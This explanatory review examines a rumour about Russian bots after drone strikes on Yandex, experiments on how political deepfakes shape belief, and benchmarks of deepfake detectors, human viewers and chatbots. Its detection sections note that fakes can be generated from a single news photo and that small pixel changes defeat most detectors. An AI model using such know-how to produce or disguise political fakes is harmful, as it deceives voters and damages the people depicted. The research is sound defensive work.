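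Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and the British party Reform UK. Zelensky also promoted the idea. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that much of the supposed confirmation came from people who felt social media had become more pleasant. DiResta argued that such claims are harder to investigate now that platforms share less data.

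The claim was based on a real chart of data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic came from the software that collects web pages for Yandex's search engine, not from social media accounts.

Graphika could test the claim because it already tracked the political communities involved. On Sunday 11 October, it counted 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts in communities around the AfD, compared with 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this 4% fall was well within the normal range, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

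Later evidence is consistent with a smaller effect. CAT-UA, a Ukrainian research group, found that pro-Kremlin messages on three of the five topics it tracked fell on 8 and 11 October, the days when strikes halted two of the data centres. In *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, Vivdych (2026) calls these declines indirect signs of a partial dip. The declines are compatible with Graphika's results if the strikes disrupted some Russian activity but did not affect the Western communities named in the rumour.

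By then the bolder version had spread widely. Six of the most shared posts had 6.3 million views between them. A Czech member of the European Parliament had published a chart that showed AfD activity down by 56% but named no platform or source, and the French newspaper Le Parisien had repeated his claim the next day.

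## Experiments on viewers: belief, persuasion and doubt about real footage

To test whether a clip changes people's minds, researchers randomly assign some people to see it and others to see something else. Any later difference between the groups comes from the clip or from chance.

Since 2020, researchers have run experiments to measure whether viewers believe the event in a deepfake happened, whether they think worse of the person in it, and whether they lose trust in other news, including genuine footage. These outcomes don't always occur together. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann et al., 2025) notes that earlier studies had asked whether people find a deepfake credible, and that researchers understood much less about whether misleading images alter beliefs.

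### The first experiments

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published the first of these experiments in February 2020. They edited BuzzFeed's 2018 Obama video so that some viewers never saw Jordan Peele reveal that it was fake. They then asked the 2,005 British participants whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

| Version shown | Answered yes | Didn't know |
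|---|---|---|
| Four seconds, the insult only | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| First 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Whole video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The deceptive versions fooled no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, and later papers often cite this as evidence that deepfakes erode trust. Watching a deceptive version raised the share of unsure viewers by 8.5 percentage points, and unsure viewers scored 0.175 lower on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives a very small fall in trust, about 0.015 points. Vaccari and Chadwick could not assign uncertainty at random, so some other trait of the unsure viewers may explain part of that fall. Every group also saw a version of the deepfake, so the reveal in the full video may have raised trust instead of the deceptive clips lowering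 it.

For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues in Amsterdam altered a television interview with a leading Dutch Christian Democrat, cloning his voice and redrawing his mouth so that he appeared to joke about the crucifixion. The faked part lasted five seconds. Of 278 participants, those who saw the deepfake rated the politician 4.31 on a seven-point scale, and those who saw the original rated him 4.62. The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, a measure based on how widely individual answers vary, which allows comparison with experiments that use different scales. Ratings of his party did not fall significantly.

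Dobber and colleagues also tested whether microtargeting, or sending a message only to people with particular characteristics, would make the deepfake more harmful. They expected the joke to do the most damage among Christians, but the clearest drop was among people with no religion. They did find a larger drop among very religious people who had voted for the party before, but that result comes from comparing 14 people with 10. The reported p-value for the politician's rating, 0.04, is from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a short, imperfect deepfake can hurt a politician, but very weak evidence about targeting.

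In autumn 2020 a larger American experiment tested whether a deepfake deceives more people than the same lie told in another way. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made their clips with industry partners and a professional actor. They showed 5,724 people a Facebook-like feed with real stories about candidates in the Democratic presidential primary. Most feeds also contained either an ordinary attack advertisement or an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, told as a deepfake, an audio clip, a text story or a sketch with an impersonator.

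A deepfake video of Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of the people who saw it, while fake audio deceived 44% and fake text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren, but not significantly more than the other false stories or an attack advertisement did.

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) gave 7,609 Americans a series of real political messages, each as a video or a transcript, and included a control condition with neither. People were more likely to believe that something had happened if they saw it on video than if they read the transcript, but video changed their attitudes only slightly more.

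### Damage to people whom viewers don't think are guilty

A clip can also hurt its target even when most viewers doubt it. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested this with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes the design. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Participants answered questions three times within a week.

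Viewers in both countries found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Their wider political views did not change, and seeing Pelosi appear to support the riot did not lead them to support it. Most of the damage to the politicians had faded by the end of the week.

A low average rating for believability can hide a minority who believed the clip, and that minority could account for much of the drop, so the result doesn't establish that disbelief offers no protection. An earlier experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries weakens this explanation. Viewers found a deepfake with implausible statements less credible than one with plausible statements, but the implausible one did more damage. If belief were the only cause, the more credible clip should have done more damage, unless the few people who believed the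 implausible one were much angrier than those who believed the plausible one. Researchers would need to report the change in attitude separately for believers and disbelievers, and even that comparison would be imperfect because belief isn't randomly assigned.

The experiments also differ on whose opinions change. Dobber and colleagues found no significant change among people who had voted for the politician's party, and thought loyalty had led them to explain the joke away. Hameleers's team found the most damage among supporters, as opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much further. Dobber's Dutch sample included only 60 past voters for the party, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The clips in Hameleers's study also made politicians contradict what they stood for, which may have been harder for supporters to excuse than a tasteless joke.

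Belief may also matter less than association when the images are sexual. In an American survey experiment with 1,904 people, explicit AI-generated images of an invented politician lowered ratings of the politician's competence, trustworthiness and leadership, and reduced participants' willingness to vote for the politician. The images were stills, and participants knew nothing else about the politician that might have weakened their effect.

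### Do the results hold for newer video tools?

A study's publication date doesn't reliably show how old its clips are. Hameleers's study appeared in March 2026, but participants watched the videos in 2021. The videos had small visual glitches, and voice actors imitated the politicians. Current tools can avoid both problems.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which artifacts, the visible or audible faults that generation leaves in a face or voice, made a message less credible. They didn't make it harder to follow, which is evidence against the idea that people distrust such clips because they are tiring to watch. Clips with fewer artifacts should therefore be easier to believe, although viewers may still doubt them if what is said is implausible.

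In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (2026), Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University tested clips that students had made with publicly available tools. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented federal housing programme, showed each person a real or AI-generated video for or against it, and then asked again. Participants did not know in advance that the study involved AI. They rated the synthetic speakers about as trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive as the real ones, and most of those who saw a synthetic video thought it was real.

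Amacher and colleagues conclude that deepfakes influence political opinion as effectively as real media, but their design can't fully support that. Every participant watched a video, so the experiment does not show how much opinions would have changed without one. The team also measured the size of each person's change and ignored its direction. They therefore counted viewers whom the video pushed away from its message, and those who simply answered differently the second time, the same as viewers it persuaded.

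The sample was also small for showing that two things are equal. If half the participants saw a synthetic video, the experiment was likely to detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, and several effects in this field are no larger than that. The safer conclusion is that an AI-generated speaker can now deliver a political argument without noticeably losing credibility. That matters for operations that use avatars, but the experiment didn't test a false scandal about a real politician.

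Recent comparisons with text are mixed. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text* describes an Irish experiment that resembles the Warren study. Researchers invented damaging stories about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, and presented them as video, audio or text among true stories. They also measured false memories by asking whether participants remembered the events. As in the 2020 study, the deepfakes fooled some people but had no clear advantage over text.

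Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) reached a similar result in a study of 982 Americans that covered the disappearance of flight MH370 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. They compared text, AI-generated still images and real video presented in a false context. AI images rarely did better than the other formats. The real footage was more credible than text for the Ukraine story but not for the MH370 story. The study provides little direct evidence about AI video, but it shows that a cheapfake can be more convincing than newly generated material.

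*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) is the main exception. In its experiment, 2,085 people saw an innocent politician accused of a sexual, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially damaged attitudes toward the politician and voting intentions, while text-only fakes did not. But it made no difference whether the makers had used AI or ordinary editing.

The experiments therefore had conflicting results on whether video is more effective than text, probably in part because the targets and scandals differed. American viewers in 2020 already had opinions about Warren, for example, and a story about a less familiar politician might have affected them more. None of the experiments found that AI video is more damaging than other fake video. They also didn't compare old deepfakes with new ones, so they can't show how much improvements in the tools have affected persuasion.

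### Warnings, labels and fact-checks

Viewers can get a warning before they see a clip, a label on the clip itself, or a fact-check, usually afterwards. Hameleers's three-wave study tested warnings and fact-checks. Reading tips on spotting fabricated news before watching had almost no effect. Reading a fact-check immediately after watching made participants even less likely to believe the footage, but did not repair the politician's reputation.

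In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, by contrast, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it. The content of the corrections may explain the difference. Petrova describes the corrections in the three-wave study as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Showing that a claim about immigrants is false does little to help Buma unless readers also learn that he never made it, whereas a fact-check of a corruption accusation clears the politician directly. Neither experiment deliberately varied the content of its corrections, so this explanation is a guess.

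A deepfake can therefore still hurt someone after viewers learn that its content is false, though it doesn't always. The format of the lie seems to matter less, since Hameleers and van der Meer found that fact-checks reduced credibility by roughly the same amount for text, AI images and video.

Labels may help people remember later what a politician really said. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) mixed invented and genuine statements by Joe Biden. In one invented statement, he said he had chosen Kamala Harris to win Black votes, while in the genuine counterpart he called her a great partner. As the title indicates, labels worked best for people who disliked Biden. This is encouraging because his opponents might be the most eager to keep believing a damaging clip. But an influence operation will not label its own deepfakes, so this result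 applies only where a platform or a tool adds the label.

Another approach is to remind people to think about accuracy before they share. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, tested this on 525 Colombians. The reminder significantly reduced their willingness to share false headlines but had no significant effect on their willingness to share an AI-generated video. The video was harmless, so participants may have seen no reason not to share it even if they recognised it as fake. A deepfake accusing a candidate of a crime would be a better test of the reminder.

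John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow ran two survey experiments, published in 2022, in which they gave people a general warning about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made people more likely to disbelieve real videos and did not help them pick out the fake ones. A correction about one clip avoids this problem because it gives people no reason to doubt other videos.

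### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described how such doubt could help the guilty. Once people know that software can fabricate a convincing recording, they have a reason to accept a politician's claim that a genuine one is fake. The politician only needs to make the evidence seem uncertain. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend and argued that educating the public about deepfakes would increase it, because the excuse depends on people knowing that such fakes are possible.

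Politicians used similar excuses before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Experts confirmed that the Fouts recordings were real.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely denying real scandals. In five experiments with 15,287 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then read a false denial that the researchers had written for the politician. One version stressed that nobody can tell any more what is true. Another blamed political opponents, to rally loyal supporters. The comparison group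 read no response.

Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, also varied whether participants watched a clip of about ten seconds or read a transcript of it. The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations.

| Denial | Scandal in text, 2021 | Scandal in text, 2022 | Scandal on video, 2021 | Scandal on video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
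| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

Schiff and colleagues cite a convention in political psychology that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and saw no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Denials helped the politician among supporters of both parties.

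The denials did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally did not reduce trust in the media. These findings are a problem for Chesney and Citron's explanation, which depends on people becoming unsure whether the evidence is real. Some voters may instead have wanted a reason to stay loyal, or liked a politician who fought back, without thinking much about the evidence.

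In a further experiment, the misinformation claim won more support than an apology, but a simple denial that did not mention fakery did about as well or only slightly worse. Much of the dividend may therefore come from the denial itself, which politicians could use long before deepfakes existed. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

The finding that false denials mostly failed against video is reassuring but old. Schiff and colleagues had predicted it because they expected people to think video was harder to fake than text. Since then, people have seen far more synthetic video, and counts of Community Notes show that accusations of AI use have become much more common on X. A denial may work better against video now than it did in 2022. Repeating the experiment with the same clips and denials could test this.

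Viewers also reject genuine clips that no politician has called fake. Barari and colleagues asked participants to judge a set of real and fake news videos. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats believed that a real recording of Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Participants were most suspicious of footage that made their own side look bad or the other side look good.

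An outsider's accusation can have a similar effect. Franziska Marquart and a colleague showed people a genuine political video and falsely described it as misinformation or disinformation. In the second wave, with 788 participants, the video had lost credibility. The effect lasted three days and appeared even when the accusation came some time after the video. The accusations did not change participants' views on the policy in the video, and participants found extreme accusations less credible than mild ones. A vague suggestion that a clip may be misleading could therefore do more harm than an elaborate claim that it was forged.

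### Alleged deepfakes in Sudan and Russia

Most of these experiments took place in rich democracies where people can check a claim against several news organisations. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) looked instead at Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. The study analysed comments on X, so it can describe how people reacted to a clip but can't isolate the clip's effects.

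One case involved an actual deepfake, a voice recording that the presenter Jonny Gould posted in March 2024. In it, the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Sudanese fact-checkers found that AI had generated the recording. Mohamed classified 106 of the most liked comments. About 82% expressed distrust and 9% accepted the post, but few of the distrustful commenters had noticed anything artificial. Of the reasons they gave, 37% concerned distrust of Gould himself and 10% concerned AI. Some thought the recording was genuine and defended what Burhan seemed to be ordering.

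In the other case, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in July 2023 that AI had produced an embarrassing recording of him and two others. The recording was authentic. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it. Commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet imitate. Others said he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Ardol's attempt at a liar's dividend failed among these commenters, perhaps because he had little public goodwill. Their argument about overlapping voices would be weaker today.

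The rumour that the RSF's leader, Hemedti, was dead lasted longer. Supporters of the army dismissed new videos of him as AI-generated, although detection tools did not support that claim. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, only 53% of the 378 people who had seen a video of him after the supposed death thought it was real. As in Gabon in 2019, opponents of the man in the video raised the doubt. Mohamed argues that such "perceived deepfakes" currently do more harm in Sudan than the small number of actual deepfakes.

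The figures describe only people who commented, who are probably more partisan than those who watched without commenting. Mohamed coded the comments in three passes, but other researchers might have sorted some differently, especially since a comment could attack the poster, the caption and the recording at once. The Beam Reports survey is better evidence of doubt among ordinary viewers, but it doesn't show how many of them would have believed the videos if nobody had mentioned AI.

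The state-linked Russian Telegram channel Voyna s Feykami ("War on Fakes") has tried to spread doubt about election footage before any particular video appeared. In September 2026, shortly before an election, it posted an AI-generated clip of a six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio, the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and the creature from the film *Alien* stuffing a ballot box. A voiceover warned that videos of election violations might be AI-generated, and the channel told readers to rely only on official sources. The clip had more than 100,000 views when Meduza published *A six-fingered Leonardo DiCaprio and the creature from Ridley Scott's 'Alien'* (2026).

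Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow authorities founded and a senior Kremlin official oversees, runs the channel. Meduza and two other outlets had earlier obtained Dialog's guidelines for answering unwelcome news. Under the guidelines, employees with no grounds to refute a story should attack its source, ask who benefits, or point out that it has no photographs or video. The ballot-box clip helps them respond when a story does have video.

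This differs from the denials that Schiff and colleagues tested because it comes in advance and accuses nobody in particular. It is closer to the experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, which found that a general warning about deepfakes makes people doubt real videos. But those participants were Americans reading a neutral warning, whereas many Russians know who is behind official messages about elections. Nobody has measured whether the clip made Russians less likely to believe evidence of fraud.

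### What one viewing in a survey leaves out

In most of these experiments, a person watched one clip once and answered questions minutes later, whereas influence operations repeat a story across many accounts and outlets. In Hameleers's study, seeing the deepfake twice did more damage to Pelosi's image among Americans than seeing it once, but did not make the clip more believable. Two viewings in a week is still far less repetition than Volodymyr Zelensky has faced in months of accusations.

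Longer exposure does not necessarily have a larger effect. The title of a field experiment published in November 2026 gives its finding: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The experiment did not test deepfake video, but its result is a reason not to estimate a campaign's effect by multiplying the effect of one clip by the number of clips.

Surveys usually remove or simplify the source as well. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners from their videos so that participants would react to the politician, not the broadcaster. This makes the comparison cleaner, but Matryoshka adds a broadcaster's logo because viewers may trust it. Friends and strangers can lend credibility too. In experiments on edited videos, with samples of 874 and 733 people, cheapfakes were no more credible than false text or images, but they could mislead people if other users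 seemed to endorse them, and an operation can buy such endorsements cheaply.

Survey experiments may also overstate a clip's effect because their audiences differ from those on social media. Researchers assign a clip to supporters, opponents and people with no interest in politics. On social media, a clip attacking a politician often reaches people who already dislike that politician, and Hameleers's team found that such people hardly changed their ratings. Survey participants also have to watch the clip, while people scrolling through a feed can skip it after a second.

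*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) warns that results for attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour. The study measured both in people who had conversations with AI, recording, for example, whether they signed a petition. A lower rating for a politician on a seven-point scale does not show how many supporters would stay at home or vote for someone else.

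Timing could matter more than any of this in a close election. The damage measured in the three-wave study mostly faded within a week, so a clip released a month before a vote might have no effect by polling day. One released two days before, like the Slovak recording, might still influence voters. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test this during a real campaign. Dobber's team avoided an election period, and Schiff and colleagues chose politicians who had left office.

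The experiments are also too small to detect an effect that could decide such an election. If 100,000 voters saw a clip and one in a hundred switched from one leading candidate to the other, the margin would change by 2,000 votes. An experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's support from about 50%, whereas Barari and colleagues had 5,724 people in total.

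## Tests of detectors and of human viewers

A fact-check can undo some of a deepfake's damage, but only after someone establishes that the clip is fake. Researchers have tested how well specialised software, ordinary viewers and chatbots detect fakes, usually by mixing real and synthetic clips and counting the mistakes. On video from the generators of 2025 and 2026, most of the software did badly and people did only somewhat better than guessing. Even an accurate detector is hard to use across a whole platform, because real clips vastly outnumber fakes.

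### How a detector works

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Developers train a neural network on labelled clips until it gives fakes high scores and real clips low ones. They don't normally specify which features it should use, so it can rely on any difference between the two groups.

Face replacement can leave an edge where the new face meets the original frame. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) mentions "double eyebrows", which can appear when the inserted face stops at the brow, and faces that jitter from one frame to the next. A detector can find the edge in a single frame but has to compare frames to find the jitter. Other detectors check whether the lips match the sound, which is particularly useful against lip-sync fakes. Generators also leave faint statistical patterns in the pixels that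 people can't see. These patterns differ between generators, so a detector trained on one generator's output may miss another's.

A detector can also learn a cue that has nothing to do with fakery. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Skyra, a detector built on a language model that can process images. Skyra receives a series of video frames, each with its time in the clip. When the team fixed the length of one generator's clips at about five seconds, keeping the same prompts and starting images, the share of fakes that Skyra caught rose from 34% to 96%. Clips ending at exactly five seconds were 49 percentage points more likely to be judged fake, but this gap almost disappeared when the team replaced the times with frame numbers and left the images unchanged. The shortcut probably came from the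 data released with Skyra, in which ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the label.

A detector's user must choose a threshold, the score above which a clip counts as fake. The true positive rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of real clips that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that real clips tend to score higher than fakes.

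### From the 2020 challenge to clips that had circulated

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 was the first large public contest. Facebook supplied more than 100,000 face-swapped clips of paid actors for training, and 2,114 teams took part. The organisers ranked them on 10,000 hidden clips, half of which came from the internet. On the internet clips, the best AUC was 0.734, well below the results on clips made the same way as the training clips. About 40% of submissions scored worse than a program that gave every clip a 50% chance of being fake, because the scoring heavily penalised confident mistakes.

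Most fakes in the contest came from the early encoder-decoder method of face replacement, so the scores are now of historical interest. Detectors have also scored lower on unfamiliar clips in later tests.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that had actually circulated. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, and later the public, submitted media they suspected was fake. The collection has 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio, in 52 languages. It is probably harder than a random sample of fakes, since people tend to submit what they can't judge for themselves.

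Three freely available video detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.96 on the data in their original papers, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on the circulated clips. Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 50%, though the individual scores they list imply about 41%. The best commercial product labelled 78% of the videos correctly. When the team retrained one of the free detectors on 60% of the collection, it labelled 75% of the rest correctly, so the companies' advantage may come mostly from more recent training data.

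The team estimated that trained analysts would label at least 90% of items correctly, because its own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they double-checked. The estimate is generous because two labellers can agree and both be wrong.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors only on political material, including 173 videos from Purdue's Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. On video, the best academic detector had an AUC of 0.74 and the best commercial one 0.78. About 82% of these videos were fake, so labelling every one fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. Several companies advertise accuracy above 98%, which means little unless they also report what share of their test clips were fake.

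### Video from current generators

Three tests published between August and November 2026 used newer generators, which create the whole scene and not just a face.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to make 2,420 five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in an interview. They tested nine detectors on these clips and 271 real ones. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.70 over the whole set, but results varied widely by generator. One detector had an AUC of 0.93 on clips that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 made from text, but 0.27 on clips from Veo 3.1, where it usually rated the real clips as more likely to be fake.

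Much of this failure comes from old training data. Retraining the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its AUC on Veo from 0.77 to 0.96. But its AUC on Kling stayed at about 0.70, and retraining on another generator, LTX 2.3, lowered its average score. Developers can't assume that just any new data will prepare a detector for the next generator.

Liang and colleagues tested detectors on videos of crises such as wars, disasters and public emergencies. They gave the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips to nine generators, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. An influence operation could make a fake the same way from one news photograph. Seven conventional detectors had an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught an average of 3% to 8% of the fakes.

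*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) is the most directly political test. Its 10,800 synthetic clips, made by eight freely downloadable generators from the same 1,350 descriptions, show invented politicians in speeches, debates, protests and similar scenes. Its 2,632 real clips come from sources such as the White House, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations. A detector called STREAM had an AUC of 0.985 on a general video benchmark and 0.714 on *CivicBench*. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of the real clips, the best existing detector caught 39% of the fakes.

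That threshold favours the detectors, because the researchers set it using the real political clips in the test. A newsroom would normally keep the threshold from training. At the training threshold, the published detectors were supposed to flag 5% of real clips but flagged between 10.6% and 15.1%, and up to 25.9% for footage from the US State Department.

| Test | Number of detectors | AUC on older or general benchmarks | AUC on this test |
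|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, circulated video | 3 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Crisis events, August 2026 | 7 | 0.68–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 (average for each generator) |
| DF26, people speaking, September 2026 | 9 | 0.76–0.94 | 0.44–0.70 |
| CivicBench, political scenes, November 2026 | 6 | 0.62–0.99 | 0.45–0.78 |

Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a detector, Tau-Anchor, which had an AUC of 0.941 on CivicBench and caught 78% of the fakes at a 5% false positive rate. Software can therefore still find usable traces in video from current open generators. But on the official statements in DF26, Tau-Anchor's AUC was only 0.715. CivicBench also leaves out commercial generators, whose videos may be harder to detect. Shykula and colleagues tested two detectors, and both had an AUC more than 0.2 lower on commercial generators than on open ones.

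All these scores come from tests in which nobody was trying to defeat the detector. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that tiny changes to a clip's pixels could make most existing detectors miss nearly all fakes, or make several of them flag nearly all real footage as fake. Tau-Anchor was harder to fool, but the changes still worked on it some of the time.

### Cloned voices

Detectors have had better results with voices, at least on recordings that resemble their training data. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested their own detector on real recordings and on synthetic speech from 138 systems, and it was right 94.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on speech from systems that work like language models, predicting a coded form of sound piece by piece. They trained the detector on a mix of public and internal data, so it may do worse on systems not represented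 in that data.

Earlier audio detectors performed much worse on unfamiliar recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard test had an equal error rate above 50% on unfamiliar recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the share of fakes missed, so a rate above 50% is worse than guessing. On Chandra and colleagues' collection, the AUCs of three free voice detectors fell from nearly perfect to between 0.43 and 0.58.

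The best commercial voice detector was right 89% of the time on that collection, but the labelling probably inflated this figure. When no source could settle whether a recording was genuine, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. Some of the labels therefore depended partly on the same type of product that was being tested.

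A private leaderboard called Podonos has compared commercial voice detectors since May 2026 and now covers 28 systems. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) is an account of the leaderboard from the company in first place, so it is not a neutral source on the ranking.

### How well people do

Müller and Choong cite a 2024 analysis that pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants. People correctly told real from fake 55.5% of the time across all types of media, and 62% for audio. An average over so many years and kinds of fake can't show how well people detect current video fakes.

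Shykula and colleagues tested about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, on silent five-second clips. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They correctly identified 76% of the real DF26 clips, a similar share to the other collections, so the extra mistakes came from better fakes.

The paper's full title, which includes the phrase "we cannot tell fake from real anymore", overstates this result. Participants called 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24% of the real ones, so they could still tell the two apart to some degree. If half the clips were fake, they would be right about 64% of the time. The title does fit the results for LTX 2.3 when that generator started from a frame of real video. People called those clips fake 25.2% of the time, almost the same rate as for real footage. Three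 detectors had AUCs of about 0.8 on those clips, so software was picking up traces that people could not see.

The reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open generators and 52.9% of those from commercial ones. They recognised only 40.7% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0, which were the hardest to spot. All five reviewers accepted 633 of the fake clips as real.

People seem to have become more suspicious of real voice recordings. Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game, and compared the results with those of a similar study from 2021. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed, going from 72.9% to 71.2%. Accuracy on fakes varied by tool, however, and was only 61.3% for clips from commercial services.

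Müller and Choong interpret the decline for real speech as growing distrust. That fits the earlier experiments in which general warnings made people reject genuine videos. But some of the real recordings in the new game came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and they may have sounded less natural. People playing a game about fakes are also more alert than people scrolling through a feed.

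Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, looked for signs that viewers' brains respond differently to a fake even when the viewers don't notice it. Earlier research had found different brain activity for real and forged Rembrandt paintings, although viewers could barely tell them apart. The team recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes and tracked their eye movements while they watched silent videos. The videos showed real celebrities, deepfakes of celebrities, or real people who resembled them.

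Neither measure differed significantly between real videos and deepfakes. The brain recordings did distinguish look-alikes from real celebrities, so the equipment could detect at least some differences. Participants identified 95.24% of the look-alikes but accepted 26.68% of the manipulated clips as real. They accepted 31.94% of the manipulated clips of widely known people, so knowing a famous face did not help them recognize deepfakes.

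Arisoy and colleagues' null result is too weak to support their conclusion that defences can't rely on an unconscious signal. Participants rejected nearly three quarters of the manipulated clips, so their brains must have processed some difference that the electrodes did not detect. Many of the clips also came from Celeb-DF, an older collection of face swaps, so the study provides little evidence about video from current generators.

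### Asking a chatbot

During the Iran war in March 2026, an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 social media posts. *Fake satellite imagery and AI war clips reach hundreds of millions* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, described the video as real and cited Newsweek and Reuters as support. A confident answer that cites well-known news outlets may be more persuasive than the video itself.

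Liang and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models that can process video. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes and the share of real clips that a model labels correctly, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.5 called almost every clip real, so it labelled more than 99% of the real clips correctly but caught only 3% to 4% of the fakes.

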